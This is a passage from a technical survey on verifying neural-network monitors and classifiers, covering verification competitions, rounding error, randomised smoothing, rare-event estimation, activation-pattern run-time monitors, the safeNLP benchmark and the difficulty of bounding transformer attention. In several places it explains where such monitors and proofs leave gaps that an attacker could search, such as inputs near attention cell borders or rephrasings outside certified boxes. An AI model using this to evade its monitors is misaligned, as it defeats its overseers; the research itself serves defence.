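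The competition changed its rules in 2026 to deal with rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the property, another could submit an input slightly outside X, and both answers could count as correct. Under the new rules, the input must lie in X exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the input gets full points, but the other tools lose none. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because borderline cases can still depend on how the software rounds.

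Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer the organisers marked incorrect. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure false proofs alone. Agate's developer reports a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

A low count is also weak evidence of soundness, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, and its developer describes its positive results as unsound, yet it received credit for 204 proofs. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties in a vision-transformer benchmark where α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers aim in the long term to require proofs that a separate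 program can check.

Rounding errors in language models can be much larger than the competition's tolerance. Khatri found that in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size moved the activations by a median of about 1% of their length. The same change in float16, which stores three more binary digits of each number, moved them about an eighth as much. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 probe verdicts.

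A developer can allow for rounding by proving that the score stays below the threshold by some margin. If rounding moves h by 1% of its length, the score w·h + b changes by at most 0.01‖w‖‖h‖, so a proof with a larger margin would still hold. However, 1% is a median, and individual activations may move further. Khatri's probes were also stable on ordinary text, where few scores lie close to the threshold, but an attacker may look for inputs whose scores do. A sound proof needs a guaranteed limit on the rounding error at each layer. Zonotopes can represent these errors as extra generators, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* applies them to errors from storing numbers at lower precision.

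### Guarantees that rely on sampling

Where no proof is within reach, a developer can run the network many times and settle for a statistical guarantee. Randomised smoothing gives one for local robustness. It replaces the monitor with a smoothed version, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common verdict. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the original monitor flags the noisy input with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, the smoothed monitor flags every input within a distance of

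σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The result holds for any architecture and any number of regions, since it uses only the verdicts.

The developer has to estimate p from samples. If σ is 0.25 and the monitor flags all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. If it flags all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 0.95. The guarantee applies to the smoothed monitor, not the original. It also covers only a ball around one input, so it cannot show that a flag is unreachable across a broad X. For text, the developer has to add the noise to the token vectors, and the radius measures distance between those vectors rather than between meanings.

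Another approach is to estimate how often a flag or a harmful output occurs on inputs from a stated distribution. Direct sampling is slow for rare events because an event with probability μ occurs about once in every 1/μ runs, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes. If the event never occurs in n runs, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n, so ruling out a probability of one in a million takes about three million runs.

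Several recent methods need fewer runs:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make harmful outputs more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to match the original. It can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ for a given prompt from 500 samples, in which direct sampling would usually find nothing.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically shift effort towards partly written outputs whose internal activations suggest that the event is more likely.
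- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It describes the event, that the model's top choice is a particular token, as a condition on the final layer's activations, much like a monitor's flagged region.

The last of these papers also reports that methods for searching over input texts often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the region is unreachable. Even an accurate estimate is not a certificate, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ still means about one event a day for a model that answers a billion queries daily, and an attacker who searches for triggering inputs can find them far more often than the estimate suggests.

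## Monitors that check activation patterns while the network runs

A run-time monitor checks only the input that has just arrived, whereas a certificate has to cover every input in X before the network runs. The size of X therefore doesn't matter to the monitor, and nobody has to define X. Some run-time monitors also differ from a probe in how they define the flagged region F. They record the activations that known good inputs produce, and F consists of all other activations.

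### Recording on/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built an early monitor of this kind for image classifiers. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each class, they store the on/off patterns that correctly classified images produce at one ReLU layer near the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features. When the network later assigns an image to a class, the monitor warns if the image's pattern isn't among those stored for that class.

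A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so harmless new images often produce one that no training image produced. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The number of differing neurons is called the Hamming distance, and γ is called the margin. With 40 neurons and a margin of 2, each stored pattern covers 821 patterns, including itself.

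To store so many patterns, the program uses a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that checks one neuron at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. To raise the margin by one, the program drops the condition on each neuron in turn and takes the union of the results. From the pattern 001 it gets –01, 0–1 and 00–, where a dash allows either value. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains. In practice the diagrams can handle only around 200 neurons, so on wider layers the developer monitors only the neurons with the largest effect on the class score.

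The network for handwritten digits misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The table converts the published percentages into counts, assuming the standard set of 10,000 images.

| Margin γ | Warnings | Warnings about misclassified images | Misclassified images without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

With a margin of 2, the monitor rarely warns, and almost a third of its warnings concern real errors, but it misses 100 of the 119 errors. The trade-off looks better for a traffic-sign network, where the monitor covered only stop signs and 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. Raising the margin from 0 to 3 cut its false alarms from 71 to 5 and the errors it caught from 8 to 6. These counts are inferred from percentages that fit a sample of just 240 images.

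Cheng and colleagues stress that every warning is genuine, because the diagram contains every recorded pattern. In the terms of the first section, the monitor reports correctly by construction, apart from software bugs. But a warning means only that the pattern is unfamiliar, and the network may still be right. At a margin of 2, the network had correctly classified two-thirds of the digit images that triggered warnings.

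### Recording ranges of values

An on/off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron fires. If a neuron never exceeded 2 in training and now outputs 50, the pattern stays the same. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record each neuron's lowest and highest value instead. For d neurons, these ranges form a d-dimensional box, which takes 2d numbers to store and at most 2d comparisons to check. This works for any activation function, not only ReLU. A single box per class can contain a lot of empty space, so the method first clusters the class's activation vectors and puts a box around each cluster. The monitor warns if the new vector lies in none of the boxes for the predicted class.

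The experiment used classifiers trained on only some of the classes in a dataset, then showed them images from all of its classes. A good monitor should warn about images from the classes missing from training. The pattern monitor ran out of memory (8 GB) on a layer of 84 neurons. On a layer of 40 neurons, it took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 digits, while box monitors on four layers together took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check them.

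More precise shapes did not help much. Octagons, which add diagonal limits for every pair of neurons, took 121 seconds on one layer and detected fewer novel images, with more false warnings, than boxes on four layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also considers zonotopes and general polyhedra, but uses boxes because they take less computation to build, store and check.

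Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor never warns about an input used to build it. They also prove that if no further input from the known classes would enlarge the monitor's boxes, then every input that triggers a warning does not belong to the predicted class. However, a developer with a finite sample can't confirm that the boxes have reached this point.

A short calculation shows how many samples a box needs. Suppose that the n recorded vectors and the new one come independently from the same source. For any one neuron, the new value is the smallest or largest of all n + 1 values with probability 2/(n + 1), ignoring ties. The probability that at least one of d neurons leaves its range is therefore at most

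2d/(n + 1).

For 84 neurons, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 0.28% with 60,000 recorded images but 17% with 1,000. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 images for each traffic sign, found that too few, and enlarged the boxes of recorded neuron ranges by 10%. For a language model's 4,096-dimensional vectors, the bound falls to 1% only after about 820,000 recordings. The real rate may be lower, because correlated neurons tend to leave their ranges together. If the inputs start to come from a different source, the bound no longer applies.

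### Building small changes into the monitor

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that when such monitors were used on a laboratory race track instead of standard datasets, slight changes, such as different lighting during the day, caused too many false alarms. To address this, the paper applies the bounding methods of the previous section while building the monitor. For each training input, the program computes a lower and an upper bound on every monitored neuron, valid for all inputs whose coordinates each differ from the training input's by at most Δ. It then extends the box to include these bounds. In the on/off version, it records a neuron as on if its lower bound is positive, as off if its upper bound is zero or negative, and otherwise accepts both values.

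Suppose the two-neuron network from earlier sections, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has only two training inputs, (0.8, 0) and (0.5, 0.1). Their activations are (0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), so both neurons are on for both inputs, and the plain box spans 0.6 to 0.8 for h₁ and 0.4 to 0.8 for h₂. With Δ = 0.1, the input to each ReLU can change by up to 0.2, so the robust box spans 0.4 to 1 for h₁ and 0.2 to 1 for h₂.

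| New input | Activations | Pattern monitor (γ = 0) | Plain box | Robust box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.05) | (0.9, 0.8) | accepts | warns | accepts |
| (0.7, −0.25) | (0.45, 0.95) | accepts | warns | accepts |
| (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | accepts | warns | warns |
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.8, 0) | warns | warns | warns |

The theorem says that if the robust monitor warns about an input, no training input lies within Δ of it in every coordinate. In other words, the monitor never warns about an input that close to a training example. The input (0.85, 0.05) is such a case. (The developer may also measure the distance at a layer between the input and the monitored one.)

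The theorem does not guarantee that the monitor warns about distant inputs. For example, the monitor accepts (0.7, −0.25), which is 0.25 away from the nearest training input in one coordinate. Even a monitor that never warns would satisfy the theorem. Loose bounds enlarge the box, so the monitor misses more, whereas in a certificate they lead to the answer "unknown".

The theorem guarantees that harmless variation will not cause false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the network handles the accepted inputs correctly. If an attacker can make the network fail by changing a training image by less than Δ, the theorem guarantees that the monitor will not raise an alarm, so a developer who worries about attacks needs another defense.

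On the race track, the robust version reduced false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%. If a camera takes ten images a second, that is one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. However, some monitors with no false alarms raised very few warnings of any kind.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) considers the extreme case of a monitor that warns about every input. The monitored system is then safe but useless, so the paper proposes statistical guarantees instead of absolute ones. A tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, stresses the importance of data from outside the conditions the system is meant for.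 Without such data, developers can't test whether a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs.

### Proving only the later layers

A run-time check can also cover the part of a proof that a verifier can't handle. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) choose a layer near the output and a set S of activation vectors at that layer. Before deployment, a verifier proves that the later layers produce no bad output for any vector in S. While the network runs, a monitor warns if the activations fall outside S. Every input therefore either triggers a warning or gets an acceptable output. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning because the proof assumes that the activations lie in S.

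They applied the scheme to a network from the carmaker Audi that takes camera images and suggests the car's next position and orientation. They wanted to prove, among other properties, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Inequalities on pixels can't practically describe a road that bends right, so they trained a small classifier, in effect a probe, to recognise such roads from the activations at the chosen layer. The verifier then searches S for a vector that the classifier labels as a right bend and that the later layers turn into a suggestion to steer far left.

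The result depends on the choice of S. If S contains every vector that an image with valid pixel values might produce, the proof needs no monitor, but the verifier then always found counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without any texture. Cheng and colleagues therefore built S from the activations of the training images, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. They recorded the range of each neuron. Because these ranges were usually too coarse on their own, they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. These limits are linear inequalities, so S is a polyhedron. Since S has this form and the remaining layers were piecewise linear, the mixed-integer encoding described earlier gives an exact answer.

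With this S, the verifier proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. It could not prove that the network never suggests going straight there, which the paper attributes mainly to the network. For other properties, such as whether there is traffic in the next lane, the small classifier did little better than chance, probably because the late layers no longer contain that information. The classifier's mistakes also limit the proof. If a fraction γ of all images show a right bend that it fails to recognise, the guarantee covers only the remaining 1 − γ.

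The early layers can have any size or architecture, because the verifier never analyses them. Rounding errors in those layers don't affect the proof, since the monitor reads the activations that the deployed network actually computes. If a developer fine-tunes only the early layers, the proof about the later ones still holds, although warnings may become more frequent and the small classifier less reliable.

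The drawback is false alarms, and the proof does not cover how often they occur. A larger S causes fewer false alarms but leaves the verifier more vectors to rule out. As long as new images resemble the recorded ones, the false-alarm rate for a box of d neurons is at most 2d/(n + 1). Adding the d − 1 differences between neighbouring neurons nearly doubles that bound.

The system could skip the proof and check the property directly, because at run time it has both the small classifier's output and the network's suggestion. It would then warn only when the network suggests steering left on a right bend, which would give the same protection with no false alarms. The proof establishes before deployment that this direct check will never trigger a warning while the activations stay in S. The activation monitor can also warn before the later layers have run. Cheng and colleagues recommend checking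 the ranges even without a proof, because unusual activations may reveal gaps in the training data.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the network out of the proof. Their program uses a model of the rest of an autonomous aircraft to compute the weakest condition on the network's sequence of outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. A monitor can then check this condition during operation.

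### Activation patterns as specifications

The run-time check is unnecessary if a verifier can also prove that every input in X leads to activations in S. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues do this in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), defining S by a pattern that fixes some of a layer's neurons as on or off and ignores the others. To find candidate patterns, they train a decision tree to predict the network's output from which neurons are on. They then use the verifier Reluplex to try to prove that the pattern always leads to that output. If the proof fails, they add more neurons to the pattern and try again.

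One experiment used an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 neurons. One pattern at the fifth layer, for the output "clear of conflict", matched 109,417 of 384,221 recorded situations, or 28%. Reluplex completed a proof within five minutes, but only after the pattern had been made stricter twice, so the proved pattern may cover fewer situations. Patterns that fix the state of every neuron up to the fifth layer cover far fewer situations, since each covers only one convex set of inputs. Reluplex proved 3,600 of these patterns, which together covered 5,532 recorded situations, or about 1.5 each.

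Splitting a proof at the fifth layer also saved time. For one property, Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove directly that X leads to the required output. With the split, it took two minutes to prove that X leads to the pattern and five to prove that the pattern leads to the output. For another property, a direct proof did not finish within 12 hours. No single pattern covered that X, so Gopinath and colleagues divided it into many parts and checked them in parallel, which took a little over three hours. More recent work on dividing proofs includes a 2026 paper by the developers of NeuralSAT, cited by Ladner and colleagues, on compositional verification with assume-guarantee reasoning.

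A pattern can also replace X itself. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) points out that robustness proofs around training images cover essentially no new images. Two images of the same handwritten digit always differ in some pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest change used in the 2021 verification competition (pixel values run from 0 to 1). The paper therefore describes each digit by the neuron states that its images share. The pattern fixes a neuron as on if it is on for at least a fraction δ of the digit's training images, and as off if it is off for at least that fraction. A lower δ fixes more neurons. The table shows how many test images follow the pattern for the digit 1.

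| δ | Images of a 1 (of 1,135) | Images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every possible image that follows the pattern. This proof covers 84% of the test images of the digit 1. The statement is false for δ = 1. For the other nine digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow the pattern with δ = 0.99, but the published proof over the whole input space is for the digit 1.

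Results on colour photographs are much weaker. For the CIFAR-10 dataset, Geng and colleagues report proofs only for images that both match an activation pattern and lie close to a given photograph. When each colour value could change by up to 0.12, they could rule out one particular wrong label for three of seven photographs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) searches for patterns that fix as few neurons as possible, since these cover more of the input space.

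A monitor that used the proved pattern for the digit 1 would warn about 16% of ordinary images of a 1. The 2018 monitor with a margin of 2 warned about 0.6% of all digits, though on a different network and without a proof. The proof shows only that the network labels every image with this pattern as a 1, whether or not a person would see a 1 in it.

### safeNLP: a verified classifier behind an unverified language model

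The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark, safeNLP, that comes closer to monitoring a chatbot. Its classifiers recognise sentences that need special treatment. One dataset contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. European law requires a chatbot to answer these questions honestly. The other dataset contains medical queries, where bad advice could do harm.

A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and the classifier reads a 30-dimensional version of it. The classifier has one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and two outputs, with about 4,000 parameters. Each input set is the smallest box that contains the vectors for all the variants of a real sentence that the classifier should flag. The variants keep the sentence's meaning, but some change characters or words and others are rephrasings by another language model, Vicuna. The property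 to prove is that the classifier flags every point in the box, so a proof rules out missed detections there.

The benchmark has 1,080 such boxes, with a limit of 20 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report these results for five of the tools:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 33 |
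| Bright | 278 | 659 | 143 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 257 |

By Zaslavsky's formula, 128 neurons can divide a 30-dimensional space into about 2 × 10^29 regions, yet two tools decided every box within the time limit. SuperSimple, which never branches, found all 662 counterexamples with an ordinary search but completed only 161 of the 418 proofs. Branching therefore accounts for most of the proofs. The classifier fails somewhere in 61% of the boxes, even though its developers trained it against attacks that search these same boxes.

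The proofs take the vectors as given, and nobody has verified the language model that produces them. A new phrasing of a question may therefore produce a vector outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A sentence with a different meaning may produce a vector inside the box, and the classifier is then certain to flag it by mistake.

The counterexamples are also hard to interpret. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, and most of its points may not correspond to any sentence, so the classifier could handle every real variant of a question correctly and still fail the test. To check whether a real sentence causes the failure, a verifier would have to trace the counterexample back through Sentence-BERT, which is a transformer.

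## Why attention and other transformer parts do not fit the region picture

Attention in a transformer such as Sentence-BERT doesn't divide the input space into polyhedra with one affine formula each, so the exact methods for ReLU networks don't apply to it. Verifiers can still bound attention's output, as premise 5 requires, but the bounds get looser with more tokens and layers.

Two properties of attention keep it from being piecewise linear. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both depend on the input, so the score is a quadratic function of the input. The softmax, which turns scores into weights, is a smooth function with no linear pieces. Replacing the softmax with a piecewise-linear function would still leave the scores quadratic.

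### A curved border without the softmax

In this example, two tokens have two-dimensional vectors, a = (a₁, a₂), which varies, and b = (2, 0), which is fixed. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so each token's query, key and value equal its own vector. The head uses hard selection instead of the softmax, copying the value of whichever token has the highest score.

For token a, the score of a itself is a·a = a₁² + a₂², and the score of b is a·b = 2a₁. The head therefore selects a when a₁² + a₂² > 2a₁, which is the same as

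(a₁ − 1)² + a₂² > 1.

This holds exactly when a lies outside the circle of radius 1 around (1, 0). The output is a outside the circle and b inside it, so it is affine on each side, but no finite list of linear inequalities describes a disc. If a linear probe flags outputs whose first coordinate exceeds 1.5, the inputs that trigger it are those in the disc or in the half-plane a₁ > 1.5.

Hard selection also makes the output jump. The two scores are equal at (1, 1), on the circle, and an arbitrarily small step changes the output from about (1, 1) to (2, 0). A verifier for ReLU networks can treat every region as closed because neighbouring formulas agree on their common border, but with hard selection they don't agree there.

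With the softmax back in place, and leaving out the usual scaling of the scores, the weight on a is 1/(1 + e^(1 − r²)), where r is the distance from a to (1, 0). The weight is 27% at the centre of the circle, 50% on the circle and 95% at distance 2. The softmax removes the jump, but the lines of equal weight are still circles, and the output is no longer affine on any patch of the plane. The output also contains a second product, because the head multiplies each weight by a value that depends on the input too. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, point out that feed-forward networks never multiply or divide one varying quantity by another.

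The two obstacles also affect premise 3, the claim that reachability is decidable. If a network contains products but no exponentials, its reachability questions are statements about polynomial inequalities. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide all such statements, but the algorithm is far too slow for a network of any substantial size. For statements that also contain exponentials, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved decidability in 1996 only if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

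### Polyhedral cells when the keys stay fixed

The border in the example is curved because token a's key moves along with its query. If the key stayed at (1, 1) while the query q = (q₁, q₂) moved, the head would select b when 2q₁ > q₁ + q₂, which simplifies to q₁ > q₂. The border would then be a straight line.

Su and Liu build on this case using tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition. Softmax attention gives key kⱼ a weight proportional to e^(q·kⱼ/τ), where τ is the temperature. Ordinary attention sets τ to the square root of the key's dimension. As τ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the key with the highest score q·kⱼ, which gives hard selection. With N fixed keys, a query q selects key i when q·kᵢ ≥ q·kⱼ for every other key j. These are N − 1 linear inequalities in q, so each selection cell is a polyhedron. Some cells are empty. For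 example, a key halfway between two others can never score higher than both.

A single head therefore has at most N cells. With H heads, a cell is a combination of one selected key per head, so there are at most N^H. The number of dimensions also limits the count. The scores have no constant term, so doubling a query doubles all its scores and leaves the selection unchanged. Only the query's direction matters, and in d dimensions a direction has d − 1 degrees of freedom. Each further block of attention and MLP can subdivide the cells of the blocks before it. Su and Liu prove that the largest possible number of affine regions grows with N as

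N^(min(H, d − 1)·L),

where N is the number of tokens, H the number of heads in each block, d the length of a token's vector and L the number of blocks. They get the lower bound by choosing weights that fold the input space, as Montúfar and colleagues did for ReLU networks.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- Only one token's vector varies, and the keys of the context stay fixed.
- The temperature is zero, the MLP blocks use ReLU, and the model has no normalisation steps.
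- H, d, L and the MLP width stay fixed while N grows.
- No border of a later block coincides with an entire region of the earlier ones.
- For the lower bound, the MLP blocks must be wide enough and enough heads must have queries and keys of at least two dimensions.

In Su and Liu's example, with 512 tokens and vectors of length 512, one head makes at most 512 cells. Eight smaller heads with the same total number of parameters could make up to 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹. For a model with 32 blocks of 32 heads and vectors of length 4,096, the exponent in the growth formula is 1,024, so doubling the prompt length multiplies the result by about 10^308. Like the maximum for ReLU networks, these counts are worst cases over all possible weights.

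A certificate for a monitor would usually have to let the whole prompt vary, which changes every key, so the fixed-key condition would not hold. Even varying only the last token breaks the condition in decoder-only models, the design behind GPT and most chatbots, because each token attends to itself as well as to the tokens before it. The keys of all earlier tokens stay fixed at every layer, but the last token's own key changes with its query, as in the circle example. The borders between the cells of two earlier tokens are then flat, and those between an earlier token and the last token are curved.

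### What the zero-temperature picture gives a verifier

Real models run at a temperature above zero. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the same key gets the largest weight at every temperature, and the cells keep their exact shape. A verifier can use the cells to determine which token gets the most weight, but not how much weight it gets.

Su and Liu also bound the difference between softmax attention and hard selection. Suppose key i outscores every other key by at least δ, and let D be the largest distance between its value vᵢ and any other token's value. The output then lies within

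D(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ)

of vᵢ. This is a sound relaxation that a verifier could use directly. However, the output is a weighted average of the values, so it always lies within D of vᵢ anyway, and the bound adds information only when δ/τ exceeds ln(N − 1). For 1,000 tokens the lead has to be at least 6.9τ for the bound to be of any use, and 11.5τ to bring the error down to 1% of D. For 100,000 tokens, a 1% error takes a lead of 16.1τ.

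A head has no such lead when it spreads its weight over many tokens or when its input is near the border between two cells. An attacker looking for inputs that the proof doesn't cover would naturally search near those borders. The bound also assumes fixed keys and values. It doesn't make the attention map piecewise affine at any positive temperature, so the region-by-region linear programs still can't be used.

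### MLP blocks and normalisation

The earlier account of a transformer's MLP block assumed ReLU neurons and left out the normalisation step before the block. Most current language models use other activation functions and include that step. In the table, z is a neuron's pre-activation, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

| Function | Formula | Behaviour | Example |
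|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | affine on each side of zero | OPT (2022) |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, z)² | quadratic when on | Nemotron-4 (2024) |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | smooth | GPT-2 (2019) |
| SwiGLU | gσ(g)·v, with g and v both affine in the input | smooth, and a product | Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Qwen3 (2025) |

With the squared ReLU, borders in the first block are still flat, because each neuron switches where z = 0. But the function on each polyhedron is quadratic, so later neurons have curved borders. Even within one polyhedron, maximising a linear probe's score means maximising a quadratic function, which is NP-hard in general.

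GELU is never larger than ReLU and at most 0.17 smaller, with the largest gap at z ≈ ±0.75. A verifier can therefore keep the ReLU regions and allow for an error of up to 0.17 per neuron, multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. With thousands of neurons in a block, these errors may add up to more than the probe's margin.

SwiGLU has no fixed error bound of this kind. Replacing gσ(g) with ReLU(g) changes that factor by at most 0.28, but the block then multiplies the difference by v, which can be large. A version that uses ReLU(g)·v from the start is still quadratic wherever g is positive because, as in attention, removing the smooth function leaves the product.

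Normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input. RMSNorm, the common choice in recent models, divides a vector u by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. In two dimensions this puts every nonzero vector on a circle of radius √2, so the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) becomes an arc. A linear probe with weights w that reads the normalised vector tests whether w·u exceeds a threshold times the root mean square of u. Unless the threshold is zero, the border in the space of u is a cone rather than a plane. Su and Liu point out that normalisation would be affine if it divided by a number fixed in advance, so researchers who build transformers for verification often change this step.

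### Bounding the products

Verifiers mostly handle attention the way they handle an unstable ReLU, by bounding each nonlinear operation between two linear functions. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published the first such method for transformers in 2020, and later papers use it as their baseline.

For a product xy, the linear bounds come from multiplying two quantities whose signs are known. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

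xy ≥ mx + ly − lm.

The upper limits of x and y give a second lower bound in the same way, and pairing the upper limit of one with the lower limit of the other gives two upper bounds. When x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the two lower bounds are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At (1, 1), where the product is 1, the first bound is −3 and the second is 1. At (−1, −1) the values are reversed. Over the whole square, each bound is on average 1 less than the product, so neither is better in general.

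The 2020 method always uses the same one of the two. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine them. Call the two lower bounds p₁ and p₂. The larger of them is p₁ + ReLU(p₂ − p₁). Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α, as CROWN does, gives

(1 − α)p₁ + αp₂,

which is a valid lower bound for every α between 0 and 1. The verifier can then search for the best α for each product by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for the slopes of ReLU neurons. Huang and colleagues arrive at the same mixtures by a different argument: since the average gap is the same for both bounds, it is also the same for every mixture, so the verifier may pick whichever mixture helps the proof at hand. They also construct curved lower bounds with a gap one-third smaller and use planes that touch them. In the example, the curved bound is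 (x + y)²/2 − 1.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on ten sentiment classifiers, measuring how much they could change the vector of one word in each sentence and still certify the result. In one-layer models, the gain over the baseline was small or absent. In six-layer models, the certified change was up to 3.6 times as large as the baseline's, and in TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, it was up to about 2.7 times as large. The gain grows with depth because errors compound from layer to layer. The standard models use ReLU and a normalisation step that leaves out the division. Huang and colleagues report that their method proved 85% of the robustness properties that existing methods could not prove.

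### Bounding the softmax

Once the verifier has an interval for each token's score, it must find the smallest and largest values of the weighted average that the head computes. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this problem exactly.

Let token j contribute cⱼ to the probe's score when it gets all the weight, and let yⱼ be the exponential of its attention score. The head's contribution is then

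(c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K)/(y₁ + … + y_K),

where K is the number of tokens. If every yⱼ except one stays fixed, this expression either rises throughout that token's interval or falls throughout it. Its extreme values must therefore occur with every score at one end of its interval, which is a corner, or vertex, of the box of possible scores.

Only K + 1 of the 2^K corners need checking to find the highest possible average. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's c, so the average is highest when the tokens with the largest c have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. Once the tokens are sorted by c, only the cut-off between these two groups is unknown, and it has K + 1 possible positions.

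Suppose three tokens have c equal to 0, 1 and 3, and each score lies between −1 and 1. If all three scores are equal, the weighted average of c is 1.33. Setting the last score to 1 and the others to −1 gives 2.47, which is the exact maximum. Setting the last two to 1 and the first to −1 gives 1.87. A verifier that bounded each weight separately would get an upper bound of 0.787 for each, and so a bound of 0.787 × 1 + 0.787 × 3 = 3.15 on the average, even though no average of 0, 1 and 3 can exceed 3.

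Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this step into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models that classify handwritten digits, with each image split into a sequence of patches. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which the verifier proved that no change of the stated size alters the label.

| Task | Change per pixel | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
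| Two digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Two digits, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Two digits, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

On pictures of clothing, with an MLP block after the attention, the certified share rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at a change of 0.02. The results are less encouraging for language models, because the certified share fell as synthetic attention problems got longer, from 18.0% with four tokens to 5.3% with eight and 0.7% with sixteen. With 32 or more tokens, the method certified nothing.

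Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no verifier can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone, so any improvement has to use information the intervals omit, such as how scores vary together. In the circle example, if a moves along the segment from (2.5, 0) to (3.5, 0), its score for itself lies between 6.25 and 12.25 and its score for b lies between 5 and 7. These intervals overlap, so they allow b to score higher, but a outscores b by at least 1.25 everywhere on the segment because both scores rise together.

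### Exact encodings and branching

Another approach is to replace the softmax with sparsemax, which returns the list of nonnegative weights summing to one that is closest to the scores. Sparsemax is continuous and piecewise linear, and it can give a token a weight of exactly zero. In the circle example, the weight of a on itself becomes r²/2 up to r = √2 and 1 beyond that. This removes both the smooth curve and the jump, but the circles remain because the scores are still products.

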